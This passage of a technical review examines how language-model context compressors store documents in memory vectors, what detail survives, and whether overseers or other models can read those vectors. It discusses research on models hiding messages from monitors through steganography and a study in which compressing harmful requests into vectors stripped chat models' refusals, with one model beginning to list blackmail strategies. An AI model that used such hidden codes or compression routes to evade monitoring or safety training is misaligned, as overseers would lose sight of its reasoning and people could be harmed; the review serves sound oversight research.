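The decoder's advantage has shrunk from 0.93 bits to 0.25, although the vectors have not changed. They always carried at least 0.93 bits of Shannon information about the answer. The adapter did not supply the missing 0.68 bits, provided that the test contracts were not in its training data. Otherwise, it might have memorised the answers.

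Some adapters are trivial. If a second model always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, it scores −1.32 bits without an adapter, which is worse than a coin toss. An adapter that only swaps "yes" and "no" raises the score to 0.68 bits. A model that is reliably wrong about the vectors is therefore much closer to using them than one that gives both answers equal probability.

Compression is a kind of processing, and it can also raise usable information. At a compression ratio of 4, for example, LatentPress's frozen decoder scored higher on long documents when given the vectors than when given the full text. The vectors cannot contain more Shannon information about the answers than the documents did. The compressor, which was trained on questions from the same datasets, must have put the content into a form that the decoder used better. Part of the gain may come only from hints about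 the type of answer used in those datasets.

### Compressing for a chosen reader

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, ask what an encoder should keep when the family of predictors that will use its output is known in advance. They frame this as a game in which Alice announces a task and a family V of predictors, and Bob trains an encoder that turns each input X into a representation Z. Alice then chooses a predictor from V that fits her training examples as well as possible, and she is scored on new examples.

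An older approach, the information bottleneck, would have Bob minimise

L_IB = −I(Y; Z) + β I(X; Z)

The first term rewards information about the answer Y, the second penalises everything else about the input, and β sets the balance. Both are Shannon quantities. If Bob scrambles Z in some reversible way, the loss doesn't change, even if no predictor available to Alice can undo the scrambling. Dubois and colleagues therefore replace both terms with usable information:

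L_DIB = −I_V(Z → Y) + β I_V(Z → Dec(X, Y))

The first term now counts only information that members of V can use, and a representation that maximises it is V-sufficient. Dec(X, Y) stands for arbitrary labels placed on inputs that share the same answer, so the second term penalises a representation that lets members of V tell such inputs apart. For instance, if Alice wants to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, no member of V should be able to distinguish a 3 from a 7. A V-sufficient representation that makes such inputs as hard as possible for V to tell apart is V-minimal. Dubois and colleagues prove that, if the input fully determines the answer, every predictor in V that best fits the training examples under a V-minimal representation also does as well as possible on new ones.

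Compressors with a frozen decoder are trained for the first half of this objective. Their training loss on answers is, up to units, H_V(Y | m), where the family V contains only that decoder. Lowering the loss therefore raises the information that decoder can use. Usually, only the small number of vectors pushes the compressor to discard anything.

V-minimal vectors are minimal only with respect to the decoders in V. Even if no decoder in V can use them to tell a 3 from a 7, the vectors may still contain the difference, and a reader outside V might find it. Overseers therefore can't assume that a contract's penalty clause is missing from the vectors because the decoder cannot state it. Another reader may be able to extract more from them than the intended decoder can.

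### Measuring the gap between two readers

The drop from 0.93 to 0.25 bits in the invented example is an instance of a measure from *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026). The paper developed it to study steganography, which means hiding a message inside one that looks innocent. The worry is that a language model might write reasoning that looks normal to a monitor but contains something only the model can use. Older detection methods compare a suspicious message with a sample of harmless ones, but nobody has a sample of language model reasoning that is known to be harmless.

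Anwar and colleagues look at what readers do with the message instead. A receiver may know the code. A sentinel, a trusted model of comparable ability, does not. Both attempt the same task with and without the message Z, and the gap is the difference between their gains:

Δ = I_rec(Z → Y) − I_sen(Z → Y)

The normalised gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, is the share of the receiver's gain that the sentinel does not get. In the invented example, it is 1 for the second model alone and 0.27 for the same model with its adapter.

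The framework allows any score in place of the logarithm, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose an auditor counts only right and wrong answers. The second model with its adapter assigns a probability of 0.8 to the truth every time, so its most probable answer is always correct, just like the decoder's. The gap in accuracy is zero, while the gap in bits is still 0.25. Measuring accuracy is enough for an auditor who needs only the right answer, but not for one who needs to know the decoder's confidence.

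The result also depends on the sentinel and the task. A gap found with a weak sentinel may disappear with a stronger one, and a test about termination dates doesn't show whether a reader can recover penalty clauses. Prior knowledge matters too, because each reader's gain is measured against what it could do without the message. For Mistral-7B with xRAG's single vector, only the six-point gain over having no passage counts.

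Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the measure. The auditor must be able to intercept the message and show it to both readers, observe their responses without letting them take irreversible actions, and run a test in which the message's effects show up. An auditor who has the stored vectors and can run the decoder can meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet for an assistant's long-term memory, where a detail may matter only months later, in response to a question that no auditor thought to ask.

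This definition counts any signal with a positive gap as steganographic, which is too strong a label for memory tokens. A sentinel whose embeddings differ in length from the memory vectors cannot take them as input, so almost any compressor would show a gap. The gap is a reasonable measure of how private the vectors are, but it is not evidence that anyone meant to hide something.

### Codes that only partners share

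A simple argument suggests there is reason to expect a large gap between decoders when engineers train a compressor and decoder together. If the compressor in a pair that works well applies a fixed rotation R to every memory token, and the decoder first undoes that rotation, the decoder's answers don't change, because D(R⁻¹Rm, q) = D(m, q), and neither does the loss. The same is true of any other reversible transformation that the two networks can learn. Since all these codes give the same loss, which one training produces depends on accidents such as the random starting weights.

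Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, showed this with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. They trained the same autoencoder several times on images of handwritten digits. The codes from different runs had nearly the same distances between images but were rotated relative to one another, so one run's decoder could not use another run's code. The paper's solution was to describe each vector by its similarity to a set of reference examples, which rotations leave unchanged. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports image tests in which this made the error 5 to 35 times lower for encoders and decoders that were not trained together. The rotation of a code is therefore arbitrary and does little to keep its content secret.

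Other codes are harder to convert. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained pairs of simulated vehicles. One flew overhead and could see which of four sectors held a goal, and the other had to drive there, guided only by one of four symbols at each step. Pairs succeeded 98% of the time, but when Chauhan and Bera combined vehicles from 25 separate training runs, success fell to 14%. Four symbols allow only 24 translation tables, and the best relabelling they could construct left at least 77% of the gap. Each symbol carried a mixture of the goal's sector and the direction to steer, which may be why no fixed table works. They did not train a more flexible translator, and a four-symbol code learned by trial and error is very different from 50 vectors trained on text. Still, the experiment shows that partners can develop a simple code that separately trained vehicles mostly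 cannot use, even after relabelling.

### What freezing the decoder changes

A frozen decoder cannot learn to undo a rotation, so the symmetry argument no longer applies. The compressor has to produce vectors that work with the decoder's existing weights, which were trained on text. This favours a less private code, since other language models were also trained on text and may process it in similar ways.

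Research on artificial communication games gives this view some support. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had a speaker network describe one of two pictures so that a listener network could pick the right one. In one version, the listener learned alongside the speaker. In the other, it had already learned from the picture captions and stayed fixed. The researchers expected the fixed listener to keep the speaker's messages closer to normal language. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) says that a fixed listener largely prevents words from drifting in meaning, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit statistical oddities in the listener.

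A listener's oddities can be enough to produce a private code. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained speakers against a fixed listener that had been trained on descriptions such as "blue circle". When speakers could use only the 15 tokens in those descriptions, they reached 90% accuracy on new pictures with their own listener and 80% with a separately trained one. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, they reached 94% with their own listener but 36% with the other, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the tokens they produced with this larger vocabulary were ordinary words for the pictures.

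Wang and colleagues attribute this to the listener's overconfidence. Most of the 51,000 tokens never appeared in its training, but it responded to them with high certainty instead of treating them as noise, and the speakers learned to use those responses. A compressor that produces memory tokens has a similar opportunity, because it can send a frozen language model vectors outside the embedding table the model was trained with. The networks in this experiment were tiny, and a large language model may respond more sensibly to unfamiliar input. But the result rules out the simple argument that a frozen, text-trained decoder guarantees a code that others can use.

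A frozen model can also reproduce the same passage from many different vectors. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, took passages of 64 tokens and searched for a vector from which a frozen model would reproduce each one exactly. Starting the search from different random points gave different vectors for the same passage. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, almost never exceeded 0.8, and some were no more alike than vectors for different passages. The straight line between two solutions always included points from which the model reproduced the passage with errors.

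In a related experiment, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) found less chaotic solutions. Their paper, *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, describes how they had frozen models produce a whole text in a single step from two trained vectors. Points on a straight line between two solutions for the same text again failed to reproduce it, but points on slightly curved paths, at most 1.2 times as long, succeeded. Solutions for the same text were almost always closer together than solutions for different texts. They conclude that an encoder could probably learn to find the regions where a text's solutions lie.

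Both experiments searched for each vector separately, whereas a compressor is a single function that always gives the same text the same vectors. Its training also favours rules that work across many texts. A translator therefore has to learn only that function, not every vector that would have worked. Two compressors for the same frozen decoder might still learn different functions, so a translator for one may not work for the other, even though the decoder can use the output of both.

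The more dependable benefit of freezing is that when the decoder is an unmodified public model, anyone who obtains the vectors has at least one model that can read them. They may have none if the decoder was retrained and kept private.

Training with several partners would restrict the code further. When Wang and colleagues trained speakers with 30 listeners at once, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar listeners closed, and the share of ordinary picture words rose from 1% to 48%. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) proves that if at least three agents learn together and every pair cooperates almost perfectly, their languages cannot be arbitrarily different. Of the compressors described earlier, ARC-Encoder comes closest to training with several partners, but each of its decoders has its own converter, so the converted vectors that reach two decoders can still be in different codes.

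## What the compressed vectors keep and what they lose

When 50 vectors replace a 1,000-token contract, detail can be lost because the vectors lack the capacity to hold it or because the compressor fails to encode it. Some experiments that search directly for the best possible vector, without a compressor, suggest that capacity is rarely the problem.

### How much text one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov and colleagues also used their vector search to find the longest passage a frozen model could reproduce from one vector, allowing up to 5,000 steps of adjustment per vector. A passage length counted as within a model's capacity if the model chose the right next token more than 99% of the time, given the correct tokens before it. By this standard, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, 512 with Llama-3.2-1B and 80 with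 the much smaller Pythia-160M. A single vector could therefore hold the whole contract, although a text of 1,568 tokens can contain 15 errors and still pass.

These texts came from old novels, which may have been in the models' training data. Fan fiction published after October 2024, too late to be in the Llama models' training data, gave the same limits. The limits were lower for random words, at 792 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 316 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

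A language model can guess much of a novel without any vector. Kuratov and colleagues measured the total surprise of each text, the sum of −log p over its tokens, with and without the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector lowered this total by about the same amount for every kind of text (4,866 on the paper's scale for novels, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words). If a text's total surprise was below the model's limit, the model reproduced it perfectly. So a contract made up of standard clauses uses much less of a vector's capacity than a list of account numbers does.

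Simple arithmetic gives an upper bound. A vector of d numbers with b bits each holds at most d × b bits, and a token from a vocabulary V carries at most log₂|V| bits. The longest text that a vector can specify, if every token is equally hard to guess, is therefore

L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

Llama-3.2-1B uses vectors of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. Its vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so a token carries up to 16.97 bits and the bound is about 1,931 tokens per vector. Llama-3.1-8B has vectors twice as long, which doubles the bound to about 3,860. On the novels, adding one vector increased the average number of tokens the smaller model predicted correctly by 426 (22% of its bound) and the larger model's by 1,094 (28%). Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, at least at first. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

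All of these vectors came from searches, not from a trained compressor. Each search ran the decoder over its text repeatedly, for up to 20 minutes with the larger models and longer texts, whereas a compressor has only one pass and cannot check the result. Kuratov and colleagues put the usual limit for exact reconstruction from trained encoders at a compression ratio of about 10, and their search achieved a ratio more than a hundred times higher. Their figures show how much text a frozen decoder can recover from compressed vectors, which is much more than compressors currently encode in them.

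A vector that stores a text may not be useful for anything else. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, ran a similar search on passages from an English blog and a Spanish university website. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all 60 passages exactly, including 40 that averaged more than 200 tokens. But without retraining the model, Sastre and Rosá could not get it to use the stored text for any other task. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) calls such vectors an extreme case of the soft prompt, since they must encode an arbitrary text instead of a task. That may explain the failure, because the search optimizes only for recitation and the resulting vector may work mainly as an instruction to recite.

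### Losing the text but keeping the answers

A compressor preserves the text if the decoder can write out the original from the memory tokens. It preserves answers if the decoder does as well on questions as it would with the original. It preserves behaviour if the decoder also acts as it would with the original, for instance by refusing the same requests. Of the properties Sastre and Rosá tested, their vectors preserved only the text. Trained compressors tend to preserve answers better than text.

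Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, measured what compressed vectors keep and what they lose. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B to process text in segments of 2,048 tokens, with gist tokens spread evenly among the ordinary ones. After each segment, the model keeps only the keys and values of the gist tokens. To find out what these still contained, they trained separate decoders to reconstruct the few tokens each gist token stood for. They also tested the compressed model on questions about retrieved documents and on synthetic recall, which requires copying details hidden in a long text exactly.

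| Compression ratio | Tokens a trained decoder recovered | Questions on retrieved documents | Synthetic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.8 | 93.9 |
| 4 | 77.3% | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 39.9% | 57.6 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 19.3% | 55.4 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 10.0% | 53.1 | 11.9 |

At a compression ratio of 32, the decoder recovered one token in ten, but the score on document questions was 86% of the original score. The model may have answered some questions from what it already knew. Either way, a high score on these questions is weak evidence that the vectors preserve the text.

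The recovery figures are also lower limits on what the vectors keep. The decoders were trained for only 2,000 steps, and a stronger decoder can recover more. Given the same gist tokens at a compression ratio of 4, a single-layer decoder recovered 53.9% and the full 8-billion-parameter model recovered 77.3%, a difference due entirely to the decoder.

Deng and colleagues describe three ways the compressed model fails, including one they call "lost by the boundary", in which it does worse near the start of a segment. At that point the model has only gist tokens for the earlier text, whereas halfway through a segment it also has about a thousand plain tokens to work from. The researchers varied the length of the context so that answers began at different points in a segment. On mathematical word problems, the model scored 49.1 with 3,072 tokens of context, which put the start of the answer mid-segment,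 and about 32 with 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which put it at a boundary.

They call another pattern "lost if surprise". They hid a sentence in a document about some subject, giving the special food of either that subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a compression ratio of 4, the model recalled both almost equally well, at just under 90%. At a ratio of 8, it recalled the food 50.7% of the time when the sentence fitted the document and 35.8% when it did not. The same test with eight-digit numbers gave 69.2% and 59.0%. This should worry an auditor, since a clause that doesn't belong in a contract is often the one that matters.

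In the remaining pattern, "lost along the way", the model starts to copy a long item correctly and then makes errors. It might, for example, get only the first half of an account number right. Deng and colleagues tested this with 32-digit identifiers. Given compressed context, the model got the first 8 digits right in 77.3% of cases, the first 16 in 52.5% and all 32 in 38.2%. Llama-3.1-8B with the full text got all 32 right every time. A constant risk of error per digit would produce roughly this decline, since a 77.3% success rate over 8 digits implies about 36% over 32.

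### Why the detail disappears

Deng and colleagues partly repaired the model by adding a reconstruction loss, in which a single-layer decoder had to write out the tokens behind each gist token. At a compression ratio of 4, this raised synthetic recall from 40.6 to 62.0. They also tried weighting training toward tokens that the model could predict much better with the earlier segments than without them, which raised recall to 54.3. At a ratio of 16, neither change added more than about a point.

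*UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, attributes much of the problem to the division into segments. It found that most tokens in a trained gist model attended little to anything before their own segment. Even when the task was to find a particular earlier passage, much of the attention went to the beginning of the current segment, which could be irrelevant, and little went to the passage. The paper traces this to the training loss. Tokens late in a segment have plenty of uncompressed text nearby, and the model predicted them about as well as a model with the full context would, so they provide little training signal for writing or reading good gist tokens.

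UniGist removes the shortcut. During training, each token can attend to all earlier gist tokens but only about 128 of the most recent plain tokens, plus 128 fixed tokens at the start that keep training stable. At every position, the model therefore depends on the gist tokens for nearly all of its context. At a compression ratio of 4, a retrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.3 on synthetic recall, compared with 61.8 for Activation Beacon, an earlier system that trains segment by segment, and 99.3 for the original model with the full text. The difference between positions also disappeared. When the researchers gave the model a larger window of plain text, recall fell again, which is consistent with their explanation.

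At this ratio, the training procedure caused much of the loss of detail. An overseer who knows only the compression ratio can't infer how much of a document survives.

Compressors that place their memory tokens after the text have a different weakness. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines ICAE, whose encoder collects information through the memory tokens' attention. Each token attends to the text independently, and nothing in the architecture makes the tokens divide it up. Their attention patterns turned out to be highly correlated, so many tokens gathered information from the same passages and left others thinly covered.

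Ye and colleagues also found that the encoder gradually loses fine detail through its successive layers. They trained a small compressor on the activations of one layer at a time and measured how well the decoder could answer questions from the compressor's output. The decoder's answers were worst with the last layer, from which ICAE takes its memory tokens.

Their alternative, ComprExIT, leaves the language model frozen and combines activations from all its layers. It then distributes the information according to a plan Π, where Πₜₖ is the amount that token t contributes to memory token k. The plan has to satisfy

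Σₖ Πₜₖ = ρₜ and Σₜ Πₜₖ = 1/K

where ρₜ is a learned measure of the token's importance and K is the number of memory tokens. Every memory token thus receives the same total, and no token can contribute more than its share. Among the plans that meet these conditions, a standard algorithm finds one that sends information where it fits best.

At a compression ratio of 4, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 66.6 on six question-answering datasets with ComprExIT and 56.2 with ICAE. It scored 66.7 with the full text and a tuned prompt. ComprExIT scored 61.9 without the coordinated plan, and 49.4 with only the last layer's activations.

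Ye and colleagues tested whether ComprExIT's vectors contain more of the text or merely suit this decoder better. They trained a network of 158 million parameters, unconnected to the decoder, from scratch to write out the text from the vectors, this time using compressors made for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With ComprExIT's vectors, the network's average loss on new texts was 0.64, which corresponds to a typical probability of 53% for the correct token. With ICAE's, the loss was 4.29, which corresponds to 1.4%. A network that knew some English might do about as well without using the vectors.

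The two compressors had the same nominal ratio, but the one that gave better answers was also far easier for a newly trained outside model to read. Similarly, among the existing methods Ye and colleagues compared, those with lower answer scores tended to have higher reconstruction losses. Pilchen and colleagues found that training on reconstruction alone makes a compressor worse, which is consistent with these results. Keeping the text seems to help with answers, provided that training also teaches the compressor to put it in a form the decoder can use to do more than recite it.

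### Larger compressors can be less faithful

*When Less is More* (2026) tested whether larger networks make better compressors, using models from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, with between 0.6 and 90 billion parameters. Each compressor turned segments of 256 tokens into 64, 16 or 4 vectors for the same frozen decoder, and was trained on both reconstruction and continuation. The larger compressors reached lower losses, and the largest generally did best on BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share.

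They did worse on questions about specific facts. Some questions tested for "knowledge overwriting", the paper's term for a model's general knowledge replacing what the source stated. For example, a text about a white strawberry comes back as one about a red strawberry. The researchers used passages with deliberately false statements, such as that Einstein was born in France, and checked whether the decoder still chose the answer given in the passage. Other questions tested for semantic drift, in which the words mostly survive but their relations change, as when "The doctor called the nurse" becomes "The nurse called the doctor".

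At a compression ratio of 16, the Llama compressors gave these results:

| Compressor size | BLEU | Correct despite conflicting knowledge | Correct on relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.82 | 78% | 83% |
| 3 billion | 0.81 | 82% | 83% |
| 11 billion | 0.85 | 70% | 67% |
| 90 billion | 0.86 | 65% | 60% |

The largest compressor had the best overlap score and the worst accuracy. The lower accuracy also hurt question answering. In a test on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the decoder wrote out documents compressed at a ratio of 4, and a model answered from that text. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 33.3 with the original documents, 24.1 with a Qwen compressor of 0.6 billion parameters, and 14.6 with one of 32 billion.

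A decoder too small for its compressor does not seem to be the cause. Even with a decoder of the same size, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen compressor scored lower on every one of these question sets than a 4-billion-parameter compressor with a 4-billion-parameter decoder.

The paper's explanation is about how the compressors arrange their vectors. The researchers stacked the memory tokens of many texts in a matrix and computed its effective rank:

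erank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, and it reflects how much the vectors vary along one direction. If they varied equally along 1,000 directions and no others, the effective rank would be 1,000. The effective rank rose from 857 for the smallest Qwen compressor to 1,169 for the largest. The researchers argue that spreading the vectors over more directions leaves plausible alternatives, such as the red strawberry, close to what the source stated. They also found that larger compressors made the decoder's next-token predictions less certain as it wrote out the text.

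The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Removing the weakest directions from an 8-billion-parameter compressor's vectors raised accuracy by less than two points on each kind of question, and removing more directions lowered it sharply. The finding about certainty also does not fit easily with the larger compressors' lower losses, because a well-calibrated decoder's average loss should match its average uncertainty.

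The effect also has limits. At a ratio of 4, Qwen compressors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had similar average scores on the questions about conflicting knowledge and about relations, and scores dropped clearly at 32 billion. On MuSiQue, however, F1 had already fallen to 16.9 at 8 billion. The two largest Llama compressors came from models built for both images and text, with the image part removed. The researchers also discarded passages that all the Qwen compressors up to 32 billion parameters handled well, so the compressors would make fewer errors on ordinary text than the table suggests.

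Still, these errors are harder to notice than missing text. Someone who inspects a memory by having the decoder write it out can tell that a garbled reconstruction is wrong, but could miss that a fluent one has swapped the buyer and the seller.

### Keeping the content but losing the refusal

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested whether a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses when a compressor has turned the entire request into memory tokens. Normally, a compressor shortens a document and the user's question remains as ordinary tokens. Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request as a stress test, because this forces the decoder to rely on the vectors alone.

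The experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two already had public ICAE compressors. The other two used ARC-Encoder, whose published encoders are for models without chat training, so these encoders were first trained for another 500 steps on general conversations. The test requests came from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and from half of a new set of 312 harmful and 312 harmless requests written with the help of a language model. Another language model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, judged whether each response was a refusal.

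The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused, first as text and then as vectors:

| Model and compressor | Nguyen and Lin's requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.7% → 20.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.6% → 91.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 20.5% → 9.0% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.9% → 31.5% |
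| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Encoder | 96.2% → 36.5% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons, though by very different amounts. They fell not only because the models lost track of the request. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer a text question about how to blackmail someone, but when it received the same question as vectors, it called it "a clever question" and began to list strategies.

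Lack of room is an unlikely explanation. Ge and colleagues built ICAE to produce 128 vectors however short the text is, so a one-sentence request takes up more positions after compression than before.

Nguyen and Lin looked for the cause inside the decoder. Earlier research had found that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on a single direction in its activations. To find this direction, Nguyen and Lin recorded the activations h at the last position of each uncompressed request and trained a simple classifier at every layer to predict from h whether the model would refuse. The classifier's weights w give the refusal direction, and w·h measures how far the activations point along it. For harmful requests that the models had refused as text, w·h was positive at all layers. When the models received the same requests as ICAE vectors, it became negative and stayed close to the values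 for requests they don't refuse.

This shows that the change happens before the model writes its first word. It does little to explain the change, however, because a model that is about to comply should have activations typical of compliance, whatever the reason. The measurement also covers only the two models with ICAE.

Nguyen and Lin then tried to bring the refusals back by editing the memory tokens. They compressed each request in their training set twice, once as it was and once with the sentence "This violates your AI safety guidelines" added in brackets. The average difference between the two versions gave a direction Δₖ for each memory token mₖ. They also trained a small classifier to estimate the probability pₖ that a memory token came from a harmful request. The edited memory token is

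m′ₖ = mₖ + α pₖ Δₖ

where α sets the strength. The decoder's weights do not change.

With Mistral-7B v0.2 and α = 2, refusals rose from 20.4% to 81.2% on AdvBench and from 16.5% to 57.5% on HarmBench. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero. Without the classifier, the models, particularly Llama-2, began to refuse those too. Gemma also rated at least 79% of the edited answers to harmless requests as good as or better than the originals.

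The repair shows that the decoder can still refuse, but it doesn't restore the model's original behaviour. At the strength that returns the HarmBench refusal rate to exactly its uncompressed level, the model refuses 81.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 62.7% when it reads them as text. In effect, the method adds a warning to requests that look harmful.

The classifier is about as simple as a classifier can be, a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector, yet it separated harmful from harmless requests well enough to keep false refusals rare. The vectors therefore still contained usable information about harm, but the decoder failed to use it. An overseer could in principle run such a classifier on memory tokens without being able to read them, although this one only had to work on requests much like those in its training data.

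Nguyen and Lin's more convincing explanation for the lost refusals is that nothing in the training penalised vectors that failed to trigger a refusal. They also attribute the loss to encoders trained purely for reconstruction, which is not quite accurate, because both ICAE and ARC-Encoder also trained on continuation and on answers to questions. The refusals may instead have been lost because the decoder treats the vectors as a document to discuss and not a request to judge, or because the extra training on conversations taught the ARC encoders to produce vectors that lead to helpful replies.

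The paper also describes the compressors' reconstruction fidelity as high but gives no reconstruction scores for these requests. The claim that the content survived while the behaviour changed therefore rests on the sample responses and the classifier. The automatic judge adds some uncertainty because it counted everything except a refusal as compliance, including answers too confused to be useful. The models are also small and mostly old, and Mistral-7B v0.3 refused only a fifth of Nguyen and Lin's harmful requests even when it received them as text.

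*AnchorKV* (2026) reports that models also become easier to manipulate when engineers shrink the attention cache by dropping entries that receive little attention. Here the cause is lost information. If a manipulative prompt draws attention away from its harmful words, the method may drop the entries for those words, leaving the model without enough evidence to refuse.

Nguyen and Lin's refusal rates are weak evidence about how a system like LatentPress handles direct requests, because it leaves the user's words uncompressed. They are more relevant to other context that should affect the model's behavior, such as a company's rules for its assistant or a warning in an earlier message. A compressor trained by distillation might preserve such effects better, because its loss compares the decoder's whole output with what the decoder would have written from the original text. But this applies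 only to the kinds of input in the training data. If those include no harmful requests, the loss never measures a missing refusal. Nguyen and Lin did not test a compressor of this type.

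## Whether another language model can use the same vectors

An overseer who doubts a decoder's answers might want to give the same 50 vectors to a different model and ask it about the contract. Researchers can test whether this would work by feeding the other model the vectors unchanged, passing them through an adapter first, or training one compressor for several decoders from the start.

### Unchanged, adapted or shared

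Another language model often can't take the vectors unchanged, because it multiplies its input by matrices of a fixed size. Each memory token must therefore contain exactly as many numbers as the model's own word embeddings, which is 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B, 3,072 for Llama-3.2-3B and 4,096 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. If the compressor writes keys and values into the attention cache, the number of layers and the size of the keys must match too. Matching sizes don't ensure that the second model can use the vectors, because nothing in ordinary training gives the seventeenth number of a Llama vector the same role as the seventeenth number of a Mistral vector.

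An adapter solves the size problem and can also translate between codes. In terms of usable information, it expands the family of readers from one model alone to that model with any adapter of the chosen kind. But someone has to train the adapter, and in practice they need to be able to run the compressor.

Training one compressor for several decoders shows whether one code can suit them all, but not whether another model could read vectors made for a single decoder.

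To allow for what each model knows without the document, one can compute the share of the document's benefit that the vectors deliver:

R = (S_vectors − S_nothing) / (S_text − S_nothing)

Here S is a model's score when it receives either the vectors, nothing, or the full text. R is 1 if the vectors help as much as the text and 0 if they don't help at all.

### One encoder for Llama and Mistral

Pilchen and colleagues trained a single ARC-Encoder for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At each training step, they picked one decoder at random and updated the encoder and that decoder's own converter. At a compression ratio of 4, the shared encoder averaged 47.5 on their six benchmarks with Llama and 45.6 with Mistral. Encoders trained separately for each decoder averaged 48.0 and 46.5, less than a point higher in both cases.

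The converters still give the two decoders different vectors, but the difference is simple because each converter is a linear map. It consists of two matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. The first reduces the encoder's 3,072 numbers per vector to 2,048, and the second expands these to the 4,096 that the decoder needs.

Pilchen and colleagues also trained one encoder to give both decoders identical vectors, without converters. They built it from Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors already have the right length for both decoders. The average score was 32.4 with Llama and 32.8 with Mistral, compared with 46.0 and 44.8 for separate encoders of the same kind. If translation and summarisation count as zero when there is no document, the averages without documents are about 20 and 22, and the identical vectors kept a little under half of the gain that separate encoders achieved over those averages.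 In the same set of runs, a shared encoder with a converter for each decoder reached 45.5 and 43.2, within two points of separate encoders.

Two models from different companies can use the same vectors if training requires it, but quality drops considerably. Most of that loss disappears when each model gets its own linear map, which suggests the vectors that work best for each decoder are related in a fairly simple way. Pilchen and colleagues attribute the compatibility to the models' similar architectures and training, so the result may not extend to models that differ more.

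### A decoder added after training

An overseer's model would normally have had no part in the compressor's training. The closest experiment uses OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pilchen and colleagues froze a finished encoder and trained only a new converter and a few special tokens for OLMo, about 15 million parameters in all. The table gives the results on SQuAD:

| Decoder | Encoder | No passage | Vectors | Full text | Share of benefit |
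|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained for Llama and Mistral | 15.3 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | Trained for Llama and Mistral | 17.1 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 86% |
| OLMo-7B | Trained for Mistral, then frozen | 11.2 | 46.4 | 67.9 | 62% |
| OLMo-7B | Trained for Llama and Mistral, then frozen | 11.2 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 59% |

A linear map with 15 million parameters cannot store the test passages, so nearly all of OLMo's improvement must come from the vectors. With the same encoder, Mistral scored 71.1 and OLMo scored 46.4, so the vectors held much information that OLMo could not use through this map. Anwar and colleagues' normalised gap, with correct answers as the score, is 1 − 35.2/54.0, or 0.35. A larger or nonlinear map might reduce it, but Pilchen and colleagues do not report trying one with OLMo.

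OLMo's full-text scores were not always measured on the full text. The model can take in only 2,048 tokens, and each test prompt contains worked examples with their own documents, so the researchers cut documents to 400 tokens. The cut probably made little difference on SQuAD, where passages average fewer than 200 tokens, but it made a large difference on HotpotQA, where documents are several times longer than 400 tokens. OLMo scored 26.5 on HotpotQA with the vectors and 22.9 with the shortened text, which is evidence that the cut removed useful text, not that the vectors are unusually good.

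An encoder trained for two decoders was no easier for a third decoder to use than one trained for Mistral alone. The averages over all six benchmarks were also nearly equal, at 33.6 and 33.9. This does not support the idea that training with more decoders makes the vectors easier for other models to use. Two decoders may be too few, since the simulated speakers that learned to use ordinary words had 30 listeners. Each decoder also has its own converter, which can adjust for that decoder's peculiarities, so there is much less pressure on the encoder to produce a common code.

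OLMo had an advantage that an overseer might lack, because its converter received the encoder's full output of 3,072 numbers before Mistral's converter reduced it to 2,048. An overseer who had only the vectors a company stored for Mistral would have to start from the reduced version. The loss may be small, because Mistral answers well from what remains, but Pilchen and colleagues didn't test this.

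### When a linear layer was not enough

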